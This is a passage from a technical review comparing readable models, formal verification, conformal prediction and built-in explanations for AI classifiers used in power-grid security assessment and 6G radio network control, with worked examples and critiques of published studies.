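In the 2025 tests by Mohammadian and colleagues on the 300-bus grid, the four-question decision tree beat the neural network by almost six percentage points. Such a tree has at most 16 leaves. A neural network should be able to represent anything a tree this small can, so the gap may partly reflect how the researchers trained the network. The result is still good evidence that a company should try a small tree before paying for something more complicated.

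A small difference in accuracy can matter a lot when real events are rare. In the earlier example with one real event in 1,000, the improvement that raised the share of alarms that were real from 9% to half would raise overall accuracy only from 99.0% to 99.9%. A difference within Rudin's "at most 1%" could therefore mean a large difference in analysts' workload, so buyers should compare false alarms at the same detection rate.

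Raw data are harder for readable classifiers to handle. Rudin acknowledges that the choice of algorithm affects performance when the inputs are pixels or sound files, and voltage readings and radio samples are similar. The waveform network of Chen and colleagues takes 640 readings, none of which means much alone. A decision tree might test whether reading 212 is above 0.3, but the result could change if the same sag started a quarter of a cycle later.

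One reply is to calculate physical quantities first and build the tree on those. With 64 readings in each cycle, the effective voltage of a cycle is

V = √[(v₁² + v₂² + … + v₆₄²) / 64]

By a common engineering definition, a voltage sag is a drop to between 10% and 90% of normal, and an interruption is a drop below 10%. If the voltage falls to 62% of normal for three cycles, two comparisons are enough to label the drop a sag, wherever it starts.

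This works less well for a transient. If one reading at the peak of the wave doubles, V rises by only about 5%, and a tree that uses only V would miss it. Engineers would have to add another quantity, such as the largest jump between neighbouring readings, and still more for combined disturbances. Each one takes expert time, and the tree can't use a pattern that nobody thought to measure. Engineers have long treated the choice of inputs as part of the problem. *Preventive security assessment*, a study of the Brittany grid, for example, compared trees with neural networks on two lists of inputs, one of which included calculated power margins.

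A neural network can also be partly interpretable. Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with examples from the training data and add up the similarities to choose a label. These were about as accurate as the black-box networks they were built from. A waveform classifier of this type could show an engineer the recorded sag that a new event most resembles, but the engineer would still not know why the network rated the two as similar.

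A black box's extra accuracy on raw data may also disappear in practice. Xiao and colleagues cite a study of wireless models that looked interpretable because activation maps highlighted the influential parts of a signal. The models relied too heavily on cues related to signal power, and their performance dropped sharply under realistic conditions.

### When the readable model is large

A decision tree with 200 leaves is hard to understand as a whole, but one case can be easy to follow. If the tree is evenly balanced, each case passes through seven or eight questions, and an operator with a few minutes to spare could follow that many. An engineer checking the whole tree would have to examine 200 paths.

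Rudin points out that a large model's predictions can still have short explanations. Suppose a security classifier consists of 200 rules and labels the grid insecure if any of them applies. To understand an "insecure" label, the operator needs to see only one rule that applies, such as "imports above 1,450 megawatts and reserve below 400 megavars". A "secure" label has no such short explanation because it requires that all 200 rules fail to apply, and wrongly labeling the grid secure is the more dangerous mistake.

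A small change in the training data can also produce a very different tree. Rudin considers this an advantage because experts can choose the most readable of several equally accurate trees. It is less helpful to operators who have learned one tree's questions and find different ones after the next update. The company could keep the old tree unless a new one is clearly more accurate.

A generalised additive model avoids long chains of questions. Its score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input:

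score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Engineers can plot each function in an additive model as a curve and see, for example, that risk starts to rise steeply when a line reaches 85% of its limit. Rudin reports that an additive model won a prize in a 2018 credit-scoring contest whose organisers had asked for black-box models with explanations, and that the interpretable and black-box models performed equally well.

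A plain additive model is limited because each input has the same effect whatever the others are. In the earlier SHAP example, the classifier scored the four states 0.10, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.90, because high loading and low reserve were much worse together than either was alone. The closest additive model gives 0.025, 0.475, 0.375 and 0.825. Every score is off by 0.075, but all four states stay on the same side of the 0.50 alarm threshold. Adding a joint function of loading and reserve would remove the error, and engineers could display that function as a small grid of colours. With many inputs, they would have to limit the model to the few pairs that matter most.

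## The case for proven performance instead of explanations

Operators can follow the calculation in a short decision tree, but control rooms already depend on equipment whose calculations hardly anyone follows. For example, few operators could describe how the software in a protection relay filters the current. They trust the relay because engineers inject test currents, measure how fast it trips, and limit what it can disconnect. Supporters of proven performance would hold classifiers to the same standard and ask for evidence of how often they are wrong, in what conditions, and what happens when they fail.

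Ofgem's paragraphs on black boxes and NIST's concept note offer some official support for relying on proven performance instead of explanations. This approach suits systems that act too fast for anyone to read an explanation.

The most basic evidence of a classifier's performance is its test record. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, tested a neural network that labels states of a 14-bus model grid safe or unsafe. It labelled 99.8% of 1,500 test states correctly, but a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 99.0%. A more useful result is that the network labelled none of the 1,485 unsafe states safe. If a classifier misses none of *n* independent unsafe cases, engineers can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*, or 0.2% here. To show a rate below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 unsafe cases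 without a miss.

That estimate holds only for states like those in the test. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026) follows a stricter checklist, which covers whether researchers used the full physical equations, tried conditions absent from training, and measured the effect on the larger system. The study trained a model on grids of 30, 57 and 118 buses and tested it on a 500-bus grid. It reported both the average error and the worst error at any bus, but did not test how the errors would affect a security assessment that relied on the model.

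### How a proof about a classifier works

A test checks one input at a time. Formal verification proves that a classifier gives the same label to every input in a stated range. Take a very small neural network that scores a grid state by the formula

s = 2·max(0, x₁ − 0.5) + max(0, x₂) − 1

Here x₁ is the loading of a major line as a share of its limit, and x₂ is the shortfall in reactive reserve as a share of the requirement. A negative score means "secure". Each max(0, …) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of neural networks.

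Suppose an engineer wants to know how the network labels states with x₁ between 0.6 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4:

1. x₁ − 0.5 lies between 0.1 and 0.2. It is always positive, so the first unit leaves it unchanged, and doubling it gives 0.2 to 0.4.
2. x₂ is also positive, so the second unit adds 0.2 to 0.4.
3. The sum lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Subtracting 1 gives a score between −0.6 and −0.2.

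Every possible score is negative, so the network labels every state in the range "secure", including untested ones. If x₁ can rise to 0.9, the first term can reach 0.8 and the score can reach 0.2. The guarantee then fails, with x₁ = 0.9, x₂ = 0.4 as a counterexample. With the same range for x₂, the guarantee holds as long as x₁ stays below 0.8.

In larger networks, this method often gives ranges that are too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. Their sum and their difference each lie between −2 and 2. Adding the sum to the difference gives twice the first input, which also lies between −2 and 2. A program that tracks only the ranges doesn't record how the sum and difference are related, so it returns −4 to 4. Ranges that are too wide can prevent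 the program from proving a true property, though they can't produce a false proof.

Better verifiers track how each quantity depends on the inputs, and split the range when the bounds are still too wide. In the small network, splitting x₁ at 0.75 proves the lower part secure, with a maximum score of −0.1, and leaves only the upper part to check. The number of parts can grow exponentially. Checking ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

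### From small grids to 138 million parameters

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis believed they were the first to verify neural networks for power systems. They rewrote each network as an optimisation problem with one on-off variable per ReLU. A solver then searches the range for the state that comes closest to changing the label. If even that state keeps its label, every other state in the range does too.

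The solver found no answer in 50 minutes for a 400-unit network on a 162-bus grid. After 80% of the network's weights were set to zero and it was retrained, the solver needed only 22 seconds, and the network was still more than 99% accurate. The search also finds weaknesses that engineers can correct. On a 9-bus grid, it found 1,152 misclassified states close to training examples. Adding them to the training data raised test accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%.

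Verifiers can now handle much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each property concerned small changes to the pixels of one image, so the proofs do not show that the classifier recognises images correctly in general.

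The competition also included networks that predict generator settings, with up to 680,000 parameters. Tools had to prove or disprove that the predictions stayed within set tolerances for line flows, voltages and other limits. The winning tool settled 68 of 69 cases, proving 62 and finding counterexamples for six. It also settled all 150 cases for a group of malware classifiers, but only 38 of 60 for a set of image classifiers chosen partly for their difficulty. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to whether a proof will succeed.

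Guarantees are even harder to obtain for language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) obtained them for individual attention layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, but not for the model's final output. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) uses sampling instead of proof to analyze stability on medium-sized grids, because the computation needed for proof rises steeply with the size of the system.

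Verifiers can be wrong too. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from one established tool, one from the winner and none from the runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Rounding causes some disagreements, because a score very close to zero may be positive on one computer and negative on another. The organisers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a grid company could run two verifiers and require scores to differ from zero by at least a small margin.

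### A proven label can still be wrong

These proofs cover only the classifier's output, so whether the grid is secure needs a separate check. Suppose a simulation shows that the state x₁ = 0.68, x₂ = 0.38 would end in a voltage collapse if another line failed. The small network scores this state −0.26 and labels it "secure", which is wrong even though the proof is still valid.

The same gap appears in real tests. In Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis's hardest case, a 162-bus grid with uncertain demand and wind, about 16% of the states that the network labelled safe were unsafe (609 of 3,757). In *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that predicts whether a failure will spread across a 24-bus grid. In 99 of 100 cases, they proved that the smallest disturbance they tried would not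 change the classifier's label. But the classifier was only about 81% accurate, and proving that a label is stable does not prove that it is correct.

Engineers can close part of this gap by using conventional methods to establish that a whole region of states is secure, then proving that the classifier labels every state in it as secure. The labels in that region are then correct as well as stable. However, the classifier is least needed there because engineers already know the answer.

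### Inputs outside the trained range

Test results and error rates are also weak evidence of how a model will perform in conditions that its developers never tried. *LLaTSA* (2026) tested stability models on the simultaneous loss of three pieces of equipment, more than in any training case. One of the comparison models detected only about 61% of the unstable cases. *Intelligent Domain Adaptation for Power System Transient Stability Assessment* (2026) likewise describes how performance falls when operating conditions change, and proposes a way to adapt a trained model to the new conditions.

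The simplest safeguard checks whether each input is within its range in the training data. That would catch the earlier example of record demand, but it would miss an unusual combination of individually normal values, such as high demand with an almost idle main line. A better detector measures how far the new state is from its nearest neighbours in the training data.

To decide how far is too far, engineers can measure the same distance for 999 normal cases kept out of training. If four of these are at least as far out as the new state, its p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. Software that warns whenever the p-value is 0.01 or lower will give a false warning on about 1% of normal states. Engineers cannot similarly guarantee how many unfamiliar states it will catch, because nobody can list those states in advance.

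### Prediction sets with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that includes the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. It works with any classifier that gives probabilities, including a black box. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) describes the standard procedure, which works like this with 999 cases:

1. Engineers set aside 999 labelled cases that they did not use for training.
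2. For each case, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high result means the classifier was badly wrong.
3. They sort the results and take the 950th smallest, because 0.95 × (999 + 1) = 950. Suppose it is 0.88.
4. For a new state, the software includes every label for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.88. In other words, the label needs a probability of at least 0.12.

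Conformal prediction can show an operator when a classifier is uncertain. A power system state with a 0.97 probability of being secure gets only the label "secure", while one with a 0.70 probability of being secure and 0.30 of being insecure gets both labels. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses this method to build classifiers that abstain in doubtful cases.

The 95% is an average, which can hide serious errors. If only 1% of states are insecure, the sets could miss every one of them and still meet the target. Engineers can fix this by calibrating separately on insecure cases, but to guarantee that the sets miss no more than one insecure state in 1,000, they need at least 999 of them. The average also includes the sets with both labels, which can't be wrong. If 40% of states get both labels, all the errors fall among the other 60%, where the error rate could be as high as 5/60,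 or 8.3%.

Results can also miss the target. *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations* (2026) tested several ways of building prediction sets. With a target of 95%, one method achieved 94.0% in one setting and 88.9% in another, while a more cautious method achieved 95.9% and 95.7%.

### Simulator checks and fallback control

A physics simulator can often check an individual label, but it takes time. According to *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* (2026), detailed simulation of how a grid responds to a fault is too slow for live use. Even the simpler calculations in Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis's 14-bus test took 0.22 seconds per state, compared with 0.00007 seconds for the neural network. At those rates, checking 10,000 states would take 37 minutes with the calculations and less than a second with the network.

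A company can use the classifier to screen every state and the simulator to check those it labels critical, as Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis suggest. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch dangerous states labelled "secure", because they never reach the simulator unless the company also checks a sample of them. The simulator may also share the classifier's mistakes. If engineers used the same simulator to label the training data, and it has the wrong limit for a line, both will be wrong about that line.

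Fallback control determines what happens when a check fails. Suppose planning studies set a fixed import limit of 1,400 megawatts, and the classifier allows operators to import 1,520 when conditions are good. If the software warns of an unfamiliar state, or the prediction set contains both labels, the limit returns to 1,400. The company loses some cheap imports, but its security no longer depends on the classifier. The warning has to come early enough for generators to make up the missing 120 megawatts. A network company could similarly slow a suspicious connection instead of blocking it, which would do less harm if the connection belonged to a hospital.

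### Objections and replies

A guarantee covers only the properties and ranges that someone specified. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis calculated how much wind power their 9-bus network would classify as safe. The result was 97.4% of the wind farm's capacity at first and 90.3% after they required generation to match demand, although the network itself had not changed. The true figure was 92.5%. Tumlin and colleagues let power injections and line parameters vary but kept the grid's connections fixed, so their proofs do not cover a state in which a line has been switched out. In network security, a proof that allows for small changes in packet counts does not protect against an attacker who splits the traffic over many connections.

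Supporters can reply that when a supplier writes down the range in which a classifier is reliable, a buyer or regulator can see what is missing and ask the supplier to add it. A SHAP chart doesn't include this range. However, this only helps with gaps that somebody notices. Rudin's readable models have an advantage here because an expert can see what they omit.

Error rates also depend on stable conditions. The conformal guarantee assumes the calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, meaning they could equally well have come in any order. A new data centre or a heat wave can break this assumption. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), which applies the method to a space launcher, warns that accuracy may fall if new data differ significantly from the calibration data.

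Engineers can respond to changing conditions by continuing to measure performance. If they expected about 950 of the last 1,000 prediction sets they checked to contain the correct label, but only 910 did, they should recalibrate or use the fallback. *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (2026) uses conformal methods to find which part of the data has changed. *Learning to Test* (2026) estimates whether the risk of breaching stability limits would stay acceptable under new conditions, such as large data-centre loads, before there are records of how the grid behaves under them. Monitoring works well for gradual change, but after a sudden change the correct labels may arrive too late to prevent the first mistakes.

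Accident investigators raise the objection that is hardest to answer. After a blackout, they cannot learn from a 0.2% miss rate why the classifier missed that particular state, or whether it will happen again. If the company saved the input and the model version, a verifier can at least determine how far around that state the classifier makes the same mistake.

A verifier can also find the smallest change that would alter the label. If the small network's inputs are x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.4, its score is −0.2, and the label can change only if at least one input moves by about 0.067 or more. This is a counterfactual explanation with a proof that no smaller change would alter the label. An engineer can learn where the label changes without learning how the network arrived at it, so Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis go too far when they conclude that a network with such guarantees is no longer a black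 box.

Investigators can look for the cause in the grid itself. In *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems*, Sabot, Labeau and Henneaux (2025) simulate enough cases to estimate the risk to a chosen statistical accuracy, then use interpretable models to identify its root causes. This analysis can show why a grid state was dangerous, but not why a separate classifier labelled it safe.

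### What operators would get from it

Of the requirements on the operators' checklist, proven performance best meets those for confidence and valid range, because prediction sets show confidence and out-of-range warnings show when an input is outside the valid range. It can also meet the requirement for timely, recorded information. Engineers do the proofs and calibration in advance, so the software only has to apply the results and save them with the input and model version.

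The other three items are partly met at best. A proof is exactly true to the model's labels, but it gives no reasons whose faithfulness could be judged. The smallest change that alters a label offers some contrast between "secure" and "insecure". If there is time to run it, a simulator can express the danger in the field's own terms by showing which line would overload. No simulator can check a traffic alarm, so a security analyst would know how far to trust the label but not where to look first.

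## The case for building explanation into 6G networks

Software can act on a prediction set or an out-of-range warning without waiting for a person to read it. Many telecommunications researchers want explanations to work the same way. They expect 6G networks to run largely without people, so the network would have to produce explanations automatically and use some of them itself.

Guo set out an early version of this idea in 2019. If a 6G network denied service to some users, it would send them a simple statement through an app, while an engineer would get a numerical analysis of the most important inputs. Guo also proposed an "XAI twin", a second AI system that would run beside the one controlling the network and explain its decisions, so that engineers wouldn't have to give up performance for clarity. *Applications of Explainable AI for 6G* (2021) found few explanation tools designed specifically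 for 6G.

Guo's explanations were for people. In *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks*, Perin, Rossi and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations should also become machine-readable signals that help the network respond to attacks, retrain its models and check alerts from other networks. Ericsson also expects explanations to support the automated management of AI models.

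Researchers and suppliers seem keener on building explanation into 6G networks than network companies are. In the 2025 survey of network companies described earlier, explainable AI was one of the least popular ways to build trust in AI decisions.

Much of the research goes beyond classification, often to systems that use reinforcement learning to decide how to share radio capacity. These systems learn by trial and error which choices earn a high reward. They may pick from a fixed list, as a classifier does, but there is no correct label to check a choice against, and each choice changes the conditions for the next one. A full explanation may therefore have to cover a choice's later effects as well as the current inputs.

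### O-RAN's three control loops

Most of these proposals concern the radio access network (RAN), the base stations and controllers that connect phones and other devices to a mobile network. The O-RAN specifications divide this network into parts with open interfaces, so an operator can combine equipment from several suppliers and add AI applications from others. O-RAN controllers work at different speeds. *EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) lists the two slower control loops as taking 10 milliseconds to 1 second and more than 1 second. The base station handles anything faster.

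| Time for a decision | Where the software runs | Typical tasks | Who can use an explanation in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 ms | The base station itself | Choosing which phones transmit next | Software |
| 10 ms to 1 s | Near-real-time controller, which hosts "xApps" | Moving phones between cells, sharing capacity, detecting anomalies | Software |
| Over 1 s | Non-real-time controller, which hosts "rApps" | Traffic forecasts, network planning, energy saving, training models | Software, and people if the decision can wait |

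An operator needs a few seconds to read one sentence. An xApp that decides every 100 milliseconds would make 50 decisions in five seconds. Only the slowest control loop, where rApps run, can leave time for a person to read an explanation and step in, and an rApp that acts every two seconds is still too fast.

For the faster loops, people can read explanations only after the decision, as engineers do when they review why a relay tripped. They also need a way to choose which explanations to read, because an application that makes ten decisions a second makes 864,000 a day.

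### What the network would do with explanations

One use of explanation is to diagnose wrong decisions. *Verifying Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Network Slice Admission Control* studies a controller that accepts or rejects requests for network slices, which are shares of the network set aside for one type of service, such as ambulance communications. The controller sometimes rejects a slice even though the network has room for it. This may be a fault, or a sensible choice if a more valuable request is likely to arrive soon. The study uses Shapley values to look for the reason, which could help an engineer tell these cases apart.

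Explanations might also help resolve conflicts between applications. Suppose an energy-saving rApp switches off a quiet cell while a traffic-steering xApp keeps moving phones to it because it has spare capacity. Software could detect the conflict from the actions alone, but explanations might show that the rApp relied on the last hour's average load and the xApp on the current load, so an engineer would know what to change. Ericsson warns that several AI agents working together can develop harmful behaviour and calls for ways to detect and prevent this.

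The network could also limit an action when the reasons for it look weak. Perin and colleagues suggest that an automatic response to a suspected attack should depend on which inputs triggered the alarm. For example, if a classifier flagged a connection mainly because of a field that the sender can fill in freely, the network might run another check before blocking it. If the attributions matched no known threat, it could pass the case to an analyst. Perin and colleagues add that the network needs a calibrated estimate of confidence, because an explanation does not show whether the decision is reliable.

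Explanations could help a company decide when to retrain a classifier, which is useful because correct labels often arrive late. Perin and colleagues propose comparing recent attributions with those from a stable earlier period. If a traffic classifier used to rely mainly on failed connections and now relies mainly on packet size, the company could retrain it before it makes many mistakes.

They present this as a hypothesis for others to test. One limit is that a fixed classifier's attributions depend only on its inputs. If attackers start sending traffic that looks exactly like a nightly backup, the correct label changes but the inputs do not, so the attributions will not reveal the change. The attributions could reveal a new combination of inputs, such as large packets at an unusual hour, even if the average of each input stayed the same. A direct statistical test of those combinations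 might also find it, and would need less computation.

The last use is reporting to customers. In some automated networks, a customer or a higher-level program states a goal, called an intent, such as keeping delay below 20 milliseconds. The software responsible for the goal sends back reports. Ericsson wants these reports to explain why the network rejected an intent, could not meet it or took a particular action. Its example report, however, gives the status as "degraded" and explains only that the delay target was not met, without giving the cause.

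### Explanation delay on a 5G testbed

An explanation that feeds a control loop has to arrive before the loop's deadline. In *XAI-on-RAN*, Basaran and Dressler (2025) measured the delay in producing explanations on a working 5G testbed at the Technical University of Berlin. A neural network forecast the download speed of a commercial 5G device mounted on a remote-controlled robot. The model outputs a number, so it is not a classifier, but the timing problem is the same.

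The total delay is

T = T(forecast) + T(explanation) + T(communication)

The study compared attention, integrated gradients and SHAP as ways to explain a forecast. Attention uses weights inside the neural network that show which past moments it emphasised. Integrated gradients moves the inputs in steps from a baseline to their actual values and adds up how strongly the output responds along the way. SHAP was limited to 16 samples. The study's preferred design combines attention with five-step integrated gradients.

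| Explanation | Total time per forecast | Use of the graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 ms | about 63% |
| Attention | 5.9 ms | about 70% |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 8.1 ms | about 73% |
| SHAP | about 20.4 ms | about 86% |

Basaran and Dressler timed SHAP separately on similar inputs rather than in the live loop. It took 20.4 milliseconds, which would still fit many near-real-time tasks, but not a service that needs a decision within 10 milliseconds. With only 16 samples, its attributions also varied from run to run.

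The combined method made each cycle about 50% longer but kept it under 10 milliseconds. This is good evidence that explanation can be fast enough for a small model with a handful of inputs and a single device. It is weaker evidence for a busy network, because the same processor also handles the radio signals, and generating explanations for hundreds of devices would leave less processing time for that work.

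The results are less clear about which explanation to trust. The text describes attention as the least faithful of the three methods, but in a direct comparison over many time windows, the combined method beat SHAP by a median of 0.41 on the faithfulness measure and attention by only 0.17. This suggests that SHAP was the least faithful.

### Passing a classifier's reasons to another application

Basaran and Dressler (2025), in *XAInomaly*, describe a true classifier. It labels a phone's connection as normal or anomalous, and other applications use the result to decide whether to move the phone to another cell. The process has four steps:

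1. An xApp compresses 20 measurements of the connection and tries to reconstruct them. Having learned mostly from normal connections, it reconstructs unusual ones badly, and it labels a connection anomalous if the error is above a threshold.
2. It sends a list of anomalous phones to the traffic-steering xApp.
3. The traffic-steering xApp asks another application what speed each phone could expect in neighbouring cells.
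4. It also asks the explanation xApp for a "confidence score", then decides whether to move the phone.

The data were 10,000 records from phones carried in cars, on trains and on foot. A simulator fed network measurements to the applications. The average of the detection rates for normal and anomalous records was 91.2% with all the training labels and 80.2% with only 100 labelled records. The second result is useful because labelled anomalies are scarce.

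About a quarter of the records were anomalous. A network company would expect far fewer anomalies in normal service, so a much larger share of the alarms would be false.

The attributions made sense in radio terms. A weak or noisy signal from the current cell pushed the score towards "anomalous". A strong signal from a neighbouring cell sometimes pushed it the other way, because the network could move the phone there.

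Basaran and Dressler trained a second neural network to predict the Shapley values, which cut the runtime from 320.4 seconds with KernelSHAP to 22.1 seconds. Both figures appear to be totals for a test run, so they can't be compared directly with the near-real-time limit of 1 second.

The confidence score has a more serious problem. Its formula is

average of |f(x) − sum of the attributions for x|

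where *f*(*x*) is the classifier's output. The score therefore measures how well the attributions reproduce the output. It does not measure whether the phone really has a problem, although the traffic-steering xApp uses it to judge how reliable the detection is. Suppose the classifier gives a healthy phone an anomaly score of 0.92 and the attributions add up to 0.91. The difference is only 0.01, which counts as an excellent result, but the alarm is false.

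Basaran and Dressler also describe a high confidence score as good in one passage, but under the formula a low score is better. A person would probably notice the contradiction, but a traffic-steering program written from that passage would treat the worst explanations as the most reliable.

### Explaining and overriding a controller

EXPLORA, from 2023, explains a controller that divides a base station's capacity among three slices: mobile broadband, large numbers of simple devices, and services that need very short delays. The controller also picks one of three scheduling rules for each slice. Its input is 90 measurements that a separate neural network has compressed into a few numbers.

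That compression makes ordinary explanations almost useless. SHAP could show which of the compressed numbers mattered, but a radio engineer can't interpret them. SHAP also took 26 hours in experiments with four or more users. Decision trees predicted the controller's choices correctly only 19% to 59% of the time in six test configurations. The Metis trees described earlier worked much better, but they imitated controllers with simpler choices.

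EXPLORA builds a graph of the controller's actions. Each point records an action and the speeds, packet counts and queue lengths that followed it. A line between two points means that the controller took one action straight after the other. EXPLORA then compares the measurements before and after each change and summarises the pattern in a small decision tree. In one case, the tree showed that the controller tended to repeat an action when the measurements were steady. To hold the current speed, it usually kept the same division of capacity.

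Fiandrino and colleagues tested this on Colosseum, a large wireless emulator that uses real radios in a computer-generated radio environment. The scenario had 42 users and seven base stations, placed to match a real network in Rome. Building the graph and producing an explanation took 2.3 seconds on average, far faster than SHAP but too slow for the near-real-time loop.

Once the graph exists, EXPLORA can use it to override the controller. It intercepts each proposed action and looks up the average reward that followed that action in the past. If that reward is below the recent average, EXPLORA searches the graph for a better action among those linked to the previous action. Suppose the recent average is 10, the proposed action has averaged 7, and two alternatives have averaged 9 and 12. EXPLORA sends the base station the alternative that averaged 12.

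Overriding the controller's actions raised the median transmission speed by 4% and speeds in the tail of the distribution by 10%. This shows that the graph is useful, but not that the controller's reasons were useful, because EXPLORA chose replacements by their past results. A simple table of actions and average rewards might have produced much the same improvement. An average can also mislead if conditions have changed, since an action that worked well on quiet evenings may be a poor choice during a football match.

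### Rewarding a controller for clear explanations

*SliceOps* (Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues, 2023) uses explanations during training. Its controllers share 100 blocks of radio capacity among the same three types of slice. Each controller earns a reward for meeting the delay limit promised to the customer, plus a bonus if its decisions depend clearly on a few inputs.

To calculate the bonus, the software converts the SHAP values φ of the inputs into shares *q* that add up to 1, and then measures how evenly they are spread:

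qᵢ = exp(φᵢ) / Σ exp(φⱼ)

H = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ

H is the entropy, which is highest when all the shares are equal. The bonus is 1 divided by the highest entropy found. With two inputs that each have a share of 0.5, H is 0.69 and the bonus is 1.44. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, H falls to 0.33 and the bonus rises to about 3.1.

In simulation, the bonus cut the median wait from 3.75 to 1.5 milliseconds for the slice that needs short delays, although both are well within that slice's 10-millisecond limit. For the slice serving simple devices, it cut the highest share of dropped traffic, excluding outliers, from 11.7% to 4.8%. With the bonus, a typical training episode took 16 seconds instead of 6, but the controllers needed fewer episodes to learn.

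Rezazadeh and colleagues treat low entropy as a sign that the controller is certain about its action. But a controller can depend strongly on one input and still be wrong. If the right amount of capacity depends equally on demand and signal quality, the bonus for low entropy discourages the controller from using both. The SHAP values also changed with the sample of background data, though less with larger samples, so part of the bonus could be noise.

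The bonus also makes later explanations harder to interpret. Training rewarded the controller for letting one input dominate, so an engineer who sees that pattern can't tell whether it reflects the network's needs or the bonus.

More recent work builds the explanation into the controller. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, by Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra, presents a neural network that produces an explanation with each decision. The network performed almost as well as the best deep-learning method and clearly better than the best rule of thumb in use. If that holds in live networks, companies would have less need for a separate explanation program in the control loop.

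### What has run in a live network

None of these results comes from a commercial network. XAI-on-RAN ran on a testbed with real radio equipment, EXPLORA on an emulator, XAInomaly on recorded data and simulated measurements, and SliceOps entirely in simulation.

The best live example is Ericsson's energy-saving controller, described earlier, which switches antennas on and off. Engineers ran SHAP checks before deployment, then used a second method to check that the controller behaved as expected in a customer's network. The second method produces plain-language answers to questions, such as that the controller switches on an antenna when throughput on one radio layer is low. Ericsson cites an announcement about the project by the Norwegian company Telenor.

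Explanations have also reached commercial software. Ericsson (2024) announced a product for network design and optimisation that explains the actions it recommends and identifies the root causes of poor performance.

In both cases the explanations were for people who had time to read them. The cases support engineers' use of post-hoc explanation, but they provide little evidence on whether a network should act on explanations automatically. Ericsson is also describing its own products, and its account of the energy-saving project includes no comparison with a similar deployment without explanations.

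Other uses are still plans. *Explainable AI for Autonomous Management in 5G/6G Networks* (Fentazi and Ksentini) aims to make a network's automatic corrections auditable but reports no results yet. *Towards Transparent 6G AI-RAN* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues) proposes a framework in which people read explanations, give feedback and enforce the company's goals. The framework's success would depend on selecting few enough decisions for people to review.

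### What telecom standards contribute

Four organisations matter most for 6G standards. 3GPP writes the main technical specifications for mobile networks, and the O-RAN Alliance writes those for open radio networks. ETSI, a European standards institute, has a group on "zero-touch" management, meaning automation with little human involvement. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, sets the overall goals for each mobile generation.

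The systems above use these standards mainly as a framework to connect to. EXPLORA runs as an xApp and uses O-RAN's existing message routes to intercept the controller's actions. According to Fiandrino and colleagues, O-RAN also requires developers to train AI applications offline before deployment, but a controller can meet this safety rule without any explanation of its actions. A supplier that calls its explanation software "O-RAN-compliant" may therefore mean only that it works with the right interfaces.

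The links to ETSI and 3GPP are looser. In 2023, Rezazadeh and colleagues described ETSI's zero-touch specifications as preliminary and highly abstract. They fitted SliceOps into ETSI's general model of automated control and themselves added the explanations. Basaran and Dressler cite a 3GPP study on managing private networks for its requirements on reliability, safety and isolation. The conclusion that such networks also need explainable AI is their own.

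These papers therefore do not establish that 3GPP, ETSI, the ITU or the O-RAN Alliance requires a supplier to explain individual outputs. A company that wants explanations should ask for the exact clause and version of any standard the supplier cites, and write the requirement into the contract if no clause requires them.

Some researchers also overstate the legal pressure. *Explainable AI in 6G O-RAN* (Brik, Chergui and colleagues, 2023) gives future 6G networks as an example of the high-risk systems that the EU's AI Act regulates. But the European Commission's draft guidelines, described earlier, would exclude many of the applications proposed for O-RAN from that category.

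### When no person reads the explanation

A critic can object that an explanation nobody reads is only another control signal. A person can compare a reason with what they know about the network and may realise that it makes no sense, whereas a program only checks whether a number is above a threshold. If an xApp moves a phone because an attribution exceeds 0.4, it is using that number just as it would use a reading of signal strength. Calling the system "explainable" could then reassure customers even though nobody has received a reason.

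Supporters can reply that the network can act on a record immediately and also store it for an engineer or investigator. This works only if the company keeps the record in a form people can understand. EXPLORA can save its explanations with the network's state and the action taken, so that engineers can use them later for debugging and quality checks.

Explanations can make alerts shared between companies easier to check. Suppose one company's classifier flags an address because of a burst of failed connections. If the company sends only the label "attack", a second company has to trust it or ignore it. If it also sends the main reason, the second company's software can look for the same burst in its own traffic, even if no person reads the explanation. Perin and colleagues suggest this kind of check between networks.

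The critic is largely right about explanations that serve only as control signals within one network, and companies should judge them by the same standard as any other signal. EXPLORA compared its overrides with no overrides, and SliceOps compared its bonus with no bonus. Neither comparison shows that an explanation works better than a signal that takes less computation, such as a calibrated probability or a record of past results.

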